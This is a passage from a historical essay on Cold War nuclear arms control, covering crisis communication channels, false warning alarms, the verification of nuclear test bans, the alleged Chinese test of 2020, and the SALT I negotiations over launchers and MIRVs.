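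The 1972 agreement was more practical. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships had bumped each other and aircraft had made mock attacks. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement banned simulated attacks and required ships watching the other navy to keep a safe distance, but did not limit the size of either fleet.

Naval officers from each side could raise complaints at the annual meetings held under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeated violations around the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and the delegation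 went to Moscow in May but skipped the usual lavish hospitality. John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

The centres, which opened in April 1988, handle routine messages between officials. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) explains that they have no crisis-management role and leave the hotline to heads of government. In practice, the Washington centre has also been used in a crisis. When American forces went on alert after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it told its Russian counterpart that the alert was not aimed at Russia, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States Nuclear Risk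 Reduction Center (NRRC)*.

Launch notices work partly because they reveal little. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988), a government testing a submarine missile need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which does not reveal the submarine's exact position. A notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay does not require a second one. The side giving notice also decides how large an impact area to declare.

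Advance notice of a launch only helps if it reaches radar operators. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after informing Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar operators. They reported a possible submarine missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin before they could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Russia and the United States later agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow to share warning data. It never opened, because of disputes over missile defence and a lack of trust, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026).

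### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack. A training scenario had got into the live warning computers. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the data directly from satellites and radars, found no missiles and ended the alert after about six minutes.

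On 3 June 1980, displays at American command posts showed two incoming missiles, then hundreds. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes, officers saw that the numbers made no sense and differed between command posts, and that the sensors had detected nothing. A faulty computer chip was putting 2s in place of zeros in messages that reported the number of missiles detected. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

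The third alarm came on the Soviet side shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The satellite had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars could not confirm his guess until about 15 minutes after the first signal, when they showed no missiles.

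A call to the other capital resolved none of these alarms, and probably could not have, because a rival asked whether it had just launched an attack would say no either way. Independent sensors showed that the two American alarms were false, while Petrov had to rely on his judgement. Communication was more useful afterwards. Five days after the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

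### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer 83, in which headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. Relations were already very bad, and Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert during the exercise.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence work, examined the episode in a secret 1990 report that was declassified in 2015. The board concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". It credited Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an air force intelligence chief in Europe, with a lucky decision to advise against raising the American alert level after he noticed the Soviet alert.

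By contrast, the historian Simon Miles found no sign in archives from the former Soviet bloc that Soviet leaders thought war was about to begin (*The War Scare That Wasn't*, 2020). He found that Soviet and allied intelligence services knew NATO's exercises well and followed this one as an exercise, and that the programme for detecting a surprise attack was still being set up. However, a memorandum by Perroots that the US government released in 2021 describes Soviet air units preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

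The evidence therefore looks good for a serious local alert but weak for panic in the Kremlin. A local alert can still be dangerous if the other side responds with its own. The hotline could not help, because American leaders did not realise at the time that anyone on the Soviet side was afraid. Advance notice of exercises suits the problem better. In 1989 the two governments agreed to give 14 days' notice of one large exercise with heavy bombers each year, but that agreement would not have covered a headquarters exercise like Able Archer.

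### The channels in 2026

Most of these arrangements have outlasted the treaties that limited weapons. The accidents agreement, the centres and the launch notifications have no expiry date. Pacific Forum's May 2026 report still treats the 1988 launch-notification agreement as a working model of cooperation under extreme tension. Winkler records that the Incidents at Sea agreement was still in force after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement Entered into Force*, the Russian parliament extended a separate launch-notification agreement with China until 2030.

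The hotline is also still in use, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013, updated in 2025). But in November 2024 Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the presidents had a secure line and were not using it. The next day Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range, yet Moscow warned Washington through the risk reduction centres about 30 minutes before the launch. The warning reduced the chance that American officers would mistake the missile for the start of a nuclear attack, though it did not protect the people in Dnipro.

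## Fitting the rule to what can be detected: nuclear test bans

Less than seven weeks after agreeing on the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union, joined by Britain, signed the first treaty to restrict their nuclear competition. It banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The three governments had tried for five years to ban underground tests as well but failed, largely because distant instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake.

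### The experts' conference and the moratorium, 1958–1961

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. One American bomb tested in 1954 yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and fear of fallout became a political force in many countries. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put pressure on the United States to do the same.

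Before negotiating, the governments asked scientists what monitors could detect. Experts met in Geneva that summer and examined four methods: sampling the air for radioactive debris, recording pressure waves in the air, recording waves in the ground, and picking up the electromagnetic pulse of an explosion. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Their report left unclear who would staff the posts and how an international body would decide that a suspicious event needed a visit.

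Underground tests were the hardest part of a test ban to verify. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, producing strong compression waves and relatively weak shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. An earthquake is a slip along a fault and usually produces stronger shear waves. When the signal is strong, seismologists can compare these waves to tell an explosion from an earthquake. When it is weak, background noise hides much of the pattern and only the nearest stations record anything, so a small test can be mistaken for one of the many small earthquakes that happen every year.

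On 22 August 1958, the day after the experts finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other nuclear powers did the same. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all hurried through more tests that autumn, then observed a moratorium for nearly three years without any inspection.

The treaty talks went less well. New American data suggested that the experts had badly understated the earthquake problem, but this later turned out to be wrong. Opponents of a ban came up with elaborate ways a country could cheat. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled the military arguing that the Soviets might test behind the moon (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

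These arguments came from a disagreement about how much detection is enough. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have accepted an imperfect system because he thought a real risk of getting caught would discourage cheating. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system.

By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed that a treaty would ban every test that instruments could identify, and a moratorium would cover small underground ones. The leaders were due to meet in Paris in May to settle the two remaining questions, the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the leaders lost the chance to reach a deal.

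The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing two days after announcing it would. Within days, Kennedy ordered underground tests. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons during 1961 and 1962.

### Twenty inspections, seven or three

American negotiators at first wanted about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Burr and Montford explain that the figure came from a plan to sample 20% of the unidentified seismic events there, which implies about 100 such events a year. The value of a smaller quota depends on how many secret tests a cheater needs. The table assumes that inspectors choose among 100 events at random and always recognise the site of a test when they reach it.

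| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one site if there were ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 90% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% |

Real inspectors would improve their odds by choosing the most suspicious events, but they might search the right area and find nothing. Better seismology also reduces the number of inspections needed. If scientists can use station data to explain all but 35 events, seven inspections cover the same 20% of unexplained events as before. By 1962 American scientists had found that fewer Soviet earthquakes looked like explosions than they had assumed, and the United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections.

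The Soviets usually offered three on-site inspections a year. In late 1961 Moscow withdrew even that and said each side should rely on its own instruments. Then, on 19 December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three, believing he was taking up an American offer. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had held two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. Afterward the Soviets thought Washington would accept two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes.

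James Goodby, an American diplomat who worked on the talks, recalled in an interview with ADST, a diplomatic oral-history association, that the official American position by early 1963 was seven or eight inspections, and he thought the United States might have gone down to five. Kennedy was willing to consider five if the two sides agreed on how inspections would work. The Americans asked what inspectors would be allowed to do, since three thorough visits might be more useful than seven restricted ones. Soviet negotiators refused to discuss it. They were more flexible about automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes". Goodby took the Soviet mission a National Geographic map marked with crosses where the Americans wanted the stations, and the Soviets marked up a map of their own.

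I wouldn't count the failure to agree on three or five inspections as a missed deal, even though the numbers were so close, because there were larger disagreements. Most of the American team doubted that the Senate would ratify a treaty with three inspections, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep testing whatever the number. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society, which was close to what Khrushchev feared. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

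### The treaty of 1963

After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted an agreement, and a draft that needed no inspectors already existed. Goodby and a colleague had written most of it in the summer of 1962 as an alternative to a comprehensive ban, but Moscow had rejected it. In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban limited to the atmosphere, outer space and under water. When negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, he ruled out even a single inspection. The Americans had tried to phone Soviet geophysicists they knew who specialized in underground tests, but none answered.

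The rest took ten days. The three governments signed on 5 August, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the need for inspectors because other tests could be detected from outside the country. Fallout drifts across borders, where aircraft can collect it, and sound from an underwater explosion travels across oceans. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, outside detection already exceeded the minimum needed to deter cheating, so neither side had to reveal anything to reassure the other.

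The drawback was that testing moved underground and became routine. Kimball and Boese report that Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Public pressure for a full ban also faded once the explosions were out of sight. The treaty therefore did little to slow the development of new weapons.

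The treaty did much more for public health. Burr and Montford cite a tentative 2001 US government study which found that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. France and China did not sign the treaty, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Explosions that large are easy to detect and hard to mistake for earthquakes. But checking compliance with the limit was difficult, because each side now had to measure the size of the other's explosions from thousands of kilometres away.

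Seismologists estimate the yield *Y*, in kilotons, from the magnitude *m* of the seismic waves:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The constant *a* depends on the rock. The upper mantle under the American test site in Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the signal, while the mantle under the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is cold and rigid and transmits waves with little loss. Later estimates put *b* at about 0.75 and *a* roughly 0.35 higher in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would therefore overestimate the yield of a Soviet test by a factor of 10 to the power 0.35/0.75, or nearly three, and would mistake a lawful 150-kiloton explosion for one of about 440 kilotons.

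American analysts did correct for the geology, but many seismologists thought they corrected too little. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations. American officials also put the uncertainty in estimates of a test's size at a factor of two, so some lawful tests near the limit were bound to look too large. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* says the treaty was stuck in the Senate in those years because of arguments over Soviet cheating. The delay made the arguments harder to settle, because the two sides were due to exchange data on their test sites' geology only after ratifying the treaty.

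Private scientists got some of the missing evidence first. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's test site. By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site, in a country that had resisted foreign monitors for almost thirty years. Their instruments confirmed that the rock there carried seismic waves very efficiently. The experiment was limited, though, because the Soviet Union was observing a unilateral test moratorium when the work began, and after it resumed testing in 1987 it required the Americans to switch off their equipment during tests.

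The two governments then measured each other's explosions directly. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists attended an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists attended a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each team lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed gave the yield. Seismologists could then check their formula for that site against a directly measured yield and judge the earlier tests more accurately. The results supported those who had said the Soviets were broadly keeping to the limit.

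In June 1990 the governments signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of the larger tests. The treaty entered into force that December, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

### The comprehensive ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size. Countries negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. The talks ended in August 1996 without consensus, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026).

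A worldwide network called the International Monitoring System checks the ban. The planned network has 321 stations, and most of them are working.

| Method | Planned stations | What the stations pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves in the ground, mainly from underground explosions |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound from explosions in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
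| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases |

Only the radionuclide stations can show that an explosion was nuclear. In October 2006 the seismic stations located North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada found traces of radioactive xenon consistent with the test. The network can now identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the level the experts promised in 1958 for underground tests.

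The treaty's limit, however, is zero. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, note that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The five nuclear powers recognised by the non-proliferation treaty all take the term to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Even so, no distant instrument can detect whether a small experiment in a tunnel has produced such a reaction.

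The negotiators meant inspections to fill this gap. Any party could request one, and if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approved, a team could search up to 1,000 square kilometres. But inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force. That requires ratification by all 44 states listed in the treaty, which were chosen because they had nuclear reactors or research programmes. Nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. Without these nine, inspections cannot begin anywhere, even though 179 countries have ratified, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ.

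As a fallback if Washington insists on testing, Rodgers and Bermudez suggest an agreement to permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, under transparent monitoring. That would bring the rule closer to what the network can detect, but it would also revive the 1980s disputes about whether a test was just above or just below a limit. Under a zero-yield ban, inspectors can prove a violation by proving that a nuclear explosion took place, without anyone having to agree on its yield.

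### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that later statements by senior officials did not settle this question. Russia's defence minister responded by proposing preparations for tests in the Arctic.

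The following February, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official in the Trump administration, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the 1996 treaty. China called the claim "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing.

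On 17 February another official, Christopher Yeaw, said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away, in the area of Lop Nur, China's test site. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. A state can muffle an underground blast so that distant stations record a much smaller event, and American officials say China did so.

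Robert Floyd heads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs the monitoring network. On 6 February he said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February he said it had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne level, and that the data were not enough to identify their cause. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change hard to explain. The statements are compatible, since the first responded to a claim about explosions of hundreds of tonnes and the second described signals too weak to classify. However, the first did not indicate that the network had recorded any signals.

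Independent analysts have not been able to settle the matter. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found that the compression waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as in an explosion. But small earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. It estimated that an unmuffled explosion producing this signal would have had a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes.

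The positions don't help much either. Osugi quotes Floyd's coordinates, which put the two events about 60 kilometres apart and, by Osugi's reckoning, well over 100 kilometres from the test site. With so few recordings, both positions could be far off.

Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area at Lop Nur from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They add that the site is large and that a test might leave no visible trace. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) re-examines the seismic data by searching noisy recordings for signals shaped like those of earlier events from the same place. Liang cites a 2020 report that found such comparisons could reveal explosions of only a few tonnes at known test sites.

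Yeaw would not say whether the United States had other intelligence. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, said he took the claim seriously, partly because Lop Nur has been so active in recent years (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). That activity is a reason to keep watching the site, but it is weak evidence of a test on one particular morning in 2020. The public evidence is too limited to show whether China tested.

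Inspectors could have helped in the summer of 2020. By 2026 the short-lived radioactive gases they look for would have decayed, so inspectors would have much less to find even if the treaty entered into force now.

### Talks about visiting test sites

If the accusation leads the United States to resume full testing, American weapons designers may gain less than their rivals. The United States has conducted 1,054 tests and China 45, so China would probably learn more from each new test. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected that if the United States tested, other countries would too, and would use the chance to catch up.

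There are also signs of interest in better checking. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration has been holding quiet talks with China about its arsenal and the suspected tests. On 30 September, NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, described an underground explosion of conventional explosives in Nevada that was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests.

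A week later CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). A Chinese account of the same report, 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), adds that they also discussed visits to test sites, that the contacts were informal, and that Reuters could not verify the story.

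The Arms Control Association calls the data on the 2020 event inconclusive. Since 2005, it has recommended confidence-building measures at test sites. Visits to the sites would not need the nine missing ratifications. Visitors could also detect very small explosions that distant stations miss, provided each government let the other bring instruments.

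## Choosing what to count: launchers, missiles and warheads

A test ban applies to an event that distant instruments may detect, but a limit on arsenals requires the parties to agree first on which objects to count. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969 and built their agreements of the next ten years around launchers, mainly because they were visible to satellites. But a launcher can hold a missile with one warhead or ten, and both countries added thousands of warheads while keeping to the limits.

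### The launcher freeze of 1972

Satellites can photograph a missile silo during the months it takes to dig, and submarines in shipyards and in port. The 1972 Interim Agreement therefore relied on satellite images, without site visits, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains. Satellites cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone inside a closed silo.

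The agreement was to last five years. It barred both sides from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. They could add submarine launch tubes up to a ceiling, but only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, built or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 (American estimate) |
| Submarine tubes before any exchange | 656 | 740 |
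| Most submarine tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to conceal its launchers deliberately. But the text and official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) show that neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. The American delegation stated that the ban on concealment mattered for places where submarines were fitted out or berthed.

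Mobile missiles were a bigger problem because a truck can move them between two satellite passes, so the Americans wanted to ban them. The Soviets refused, and the Americans settled for a declaration that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

Both sides could also put new missiles in old silos if they enlarged the silos' dimensions by no more than 10 to 15%. A silo made 15% wider and 15% deeper has about 50% more volume. The two delegations never agreed on what made a missile "heavy", and the Soviet Union later replaced many of its light missiles with the SS-19, which was much larger and carried six warheads.

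The unequal ceilings were hard to defend in Washington. According to *SALT Treaties*, they left out bombers and the American nuclear forces based near the Soviet Union, and the United States led in both. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office adds that the higher Soviet numbers offset an American lead in warheads and accuracy. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the American total was the force the Pentagon had chosen long before the talks. But a State Department official, quoted by the historian Stephan Kieninger (2016) in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, warned in May 1972 that only about 5% of Americans would accept the argument that Moscow had been building missiles while Washington had not.

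### Why limit defences?

On the same day, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Suppose a country wants 200 warheads to get through in retaliation, and its rival builds 100 interceptors that can each stop one warhead. The country now needs 300 surviving warheads. Its rival sees the larger force and builds more interceptors, so the country needs still more warheads. Some American officials argued in 1970 that strict limits on defences would remove this pressure to build more offensive weapons, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press).

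Such a race looked likely. The Soviet Union had 64 interceptor launchers around Moscow in early 1970, and American officials thought it could have 2,100 by the end of the decade. The United States planned 879. These figures come from *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (1970), a memorandum by Ronald Spiers, a State Department official who wanted very low limits on both sides' defences. The treaty held each side to 200 interceptors, later 100, far below both the Soviet projection and the American plan.

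Spiers worried about radars as much as about interceptors. Defending a whole country requires many large radars, which take a long time to build. A government that already had them could add interceptors quickly or secretly upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles. The treaty therefore restricted where the parties could put powerful radars.

The treaty, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, prevented a race to build defences but did not slow the growth of offensive forces. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that the competition "didn't skip a beat". Missiles with several separately aimed warheads (MIRVs) had seemed necessary partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. Both governments kept building them after the treaty because the design also let one missile destroy several targets. The parties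 agreed to ban interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead but set no such limit on offensive missiles.

### One hundred launchers, three hundred warheads

Suppose two rivals each have 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, and both refit every missile with three warheads. Under a treaty that limits launchers, each side's count is still 100, although each side now has 300 warheads.

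The refit also rewards striking first, as eight-warhead missiles did in the earlier example, even if some warheads fail. Suppose the attacker aims two warheads at each silo it targets, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its silo, independently of the others. Together, the two have a 96% chance of destroying it (1 − 0.2²).

| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
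| Launchers counted on each side | 100 | 100 |
| Warheads on each side | 100 | 300 |
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 67 |
| Silos it can expect to destroy | 48 | 96 |
| Attacker's warheads left | 0 | 99 |
| Victim's warheads left | 52 | 12 |

With three warheads on each missile, the attacker keeps a third of its force and the victim keeps 4% of its own. In general, an attacker that puts *m* warheads on each missile and aims two at each silo uses 2/*m* missiles per silo, so the exchange favours whoever fires first when *m* is greater than two.

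Submarines at sea weaken this result. MIRVs even strengthen a submarine force's ability to retaliate, because each surviving missile can hit more targets. The danger came mainly from MIRVed missiles in silos, which are valuable targets at known locations.

### The failure to ban MIRVs, 1968–1972

President Johnson approved the American MIRV programme in January 1965, and the first flight test was on 16 August 1968. Johnson hoped to open arms talks that autumn, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia a few days after the test prevented them. Nixon took office in January 1969 and needed most of the year to settle his position. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and had scheduled 21 more tests for the following year.

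The delay mattered because outsiders could detect MIRVs only during flight tests, when sensors could follow the warheads as they separated. Once a missile was in its silo, nobody outside could tell how many warheads it carried. Spiers concluded that checking a ban on deployment alone would require random inspections of warheads, which Moscow would almost certainly refuse, but that satellites and radars could check a ban on flight tests. Such a ban would be useful only if it began before either side had tested enough to trust its MIRVs.

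Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency and chief negotiator at SALT, proposed an early halt called "Stop Where We Are". It would have frozen missile launchers and banned MIRVs and missile defences. His agency warned in 1969 that 400 large Soviet missiles might one day carry 3,200 accurate warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium on tests "implies trust" in an unpredictable adversary. Nixon did not let Smith present the plan to the Soviets.

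Congress kept pressing the administration, and the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging a halt to new deployments. In April 1970 the administration finally proposed a ban, and the Soviets replied with a proposal of their own.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

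The American terms would have stopped Soviet MIRV tests before they began, but the United States, which had almost finished its own tests, could have kept making and storing MIRVs. The Soviet terms would have let the Soviet Union catch up on testing, and the United States would have had no way to check what Soviet factories were producing.

Kieninger finds that Nixon and Kissinger included inspections because they knew Moscow would refuse. Kissinger's memoirs support this. He explained that the offer would give Washington "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations", in a passage Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009). The American conditions also included inspections of anti-aircraft missile sites and the dismantling of early-warning radars.

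The United States completed its tests that summer. In December a presidential advisory committee under John McCloy, a lawyer and former diplomat, urged Nixon to try again. The committee wanted both governments to ban tests, production and deployment. It did not want to require on-site inspection, which it thought would add little. During negotiations, the United States would pause deployment and the Soviet Union would pause testing. The committee pointed out that Washington had never offered Moscow a test ban without inspectors. Kissinger (1970) replied on 24 December that the Soviet delegates had been "extremely coy" about MIRVs and that Soviet deployment might already have begun.

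Some American officials also suggested that the Soviets had already gone too far for a ban to work. The Soviet Union had tested a missile that released three warheads, but it could not aim them separately. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, telling Congress in 1972 that he had "never gotten into the semantics" of that difference. The difference mattered because warheads that land close together can't destroy silos that are far apart.

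### More warheads, and second thoughts

The Interim Agreement did not mention MIRVs, and the United States was already deploying them when Nixon signed it. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, calculated that the 1,710 missiles the United States was allowed would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the agreement even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs too.

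The Soviet Union began testing true MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. It then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Both superpowers' arsenals eventually passed 10,000 warheads.

Kissinger was alarmed even before the Soviet tests. In March 1973 he told a colleague that equal numbers of MIRVs would not help, because "that just makes it a first strike world again". In May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, though the United States would keep the ones it had. Brezhnev refused. A few months later Kissinger privately called the American position on MIRVs "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

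On 3 December 1974, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Krepon doubts that Kissinger had misunderstood them, since in July 1970 he had sent Nixon a memorandum on how Soviet MIRVs would endanger American silos. Edmund Muskie, a senator at the time, complained in *Kissinger the Revisionist* in the Los Angeles Times that the Senate had warned Kissinger too.

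### Was a ban within reach?

Kieninger thinks the early months of Nixon's presidency offered a unique chance to stop MIRVs. Outside sensors could have verified a ban on MIRV tests, and support for one extended beyond the arms control agency. Two of Kissinger's aides were attracted to Smith's plan, and even Laird briefly accepted in June 1969 that a MIRV ban would serve American interests. The Soviets were keen to limit missile defences, which would have weakened a main argument for MIRVs. As late as July 1971 their chief negotiator was exploring a complete ban on missile defences, but Nixon blocked an American proposal for one.

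Krepon disagrees. He thinks hard-liners in both capitals considered MIRVs necessary and designed their proposals to avoid a ban. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I, but he doubted that Nixon could have overcome the Pentagon and then persuaded Moscow. Soviet behaviour gives this view some support. The Soviet delegation did not raise MIRVs in 1969 and left testing out of its 1970 proposal. Hyland told Kissinger in *The Soviet SALT Position* that a full Soviet draft in the next round of talks did not mention MIRVs as such.

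Judging by the records, the White House saw SALT partly as a way to compete. Kissinger told senators in 1972 that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. Gavin, whom Kieninger cites, argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted to regain nuclear superiority but knew that Americans would not pay for a larger arms race. Smith had correctly warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

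But there was a serious military case for MIRVs. The Soviets were adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Congress was reluctant to pay for more American ones. Laird later argued that MIRVs were the only feasible response, since they cheaply increased the number of warheads likely to survive a Soviet attack.

The best opportunity for a test ban was probably in 1969, when the United States had made only a few tests and a ban might have left both countries without MIRVs they could trust. By late 1970 a test ban alone would have locked in an American lead, much as the 1964 missile freeze that Moscow rejected would have done. McCloy proposed exchanging an American pause for a Soviet one, which addressed that objection, but the White House never offered it. Kieninger's sources are almost entirely American, so they show much more clearly that Washington did not want a ban than whether Moscow would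 have accepted one.

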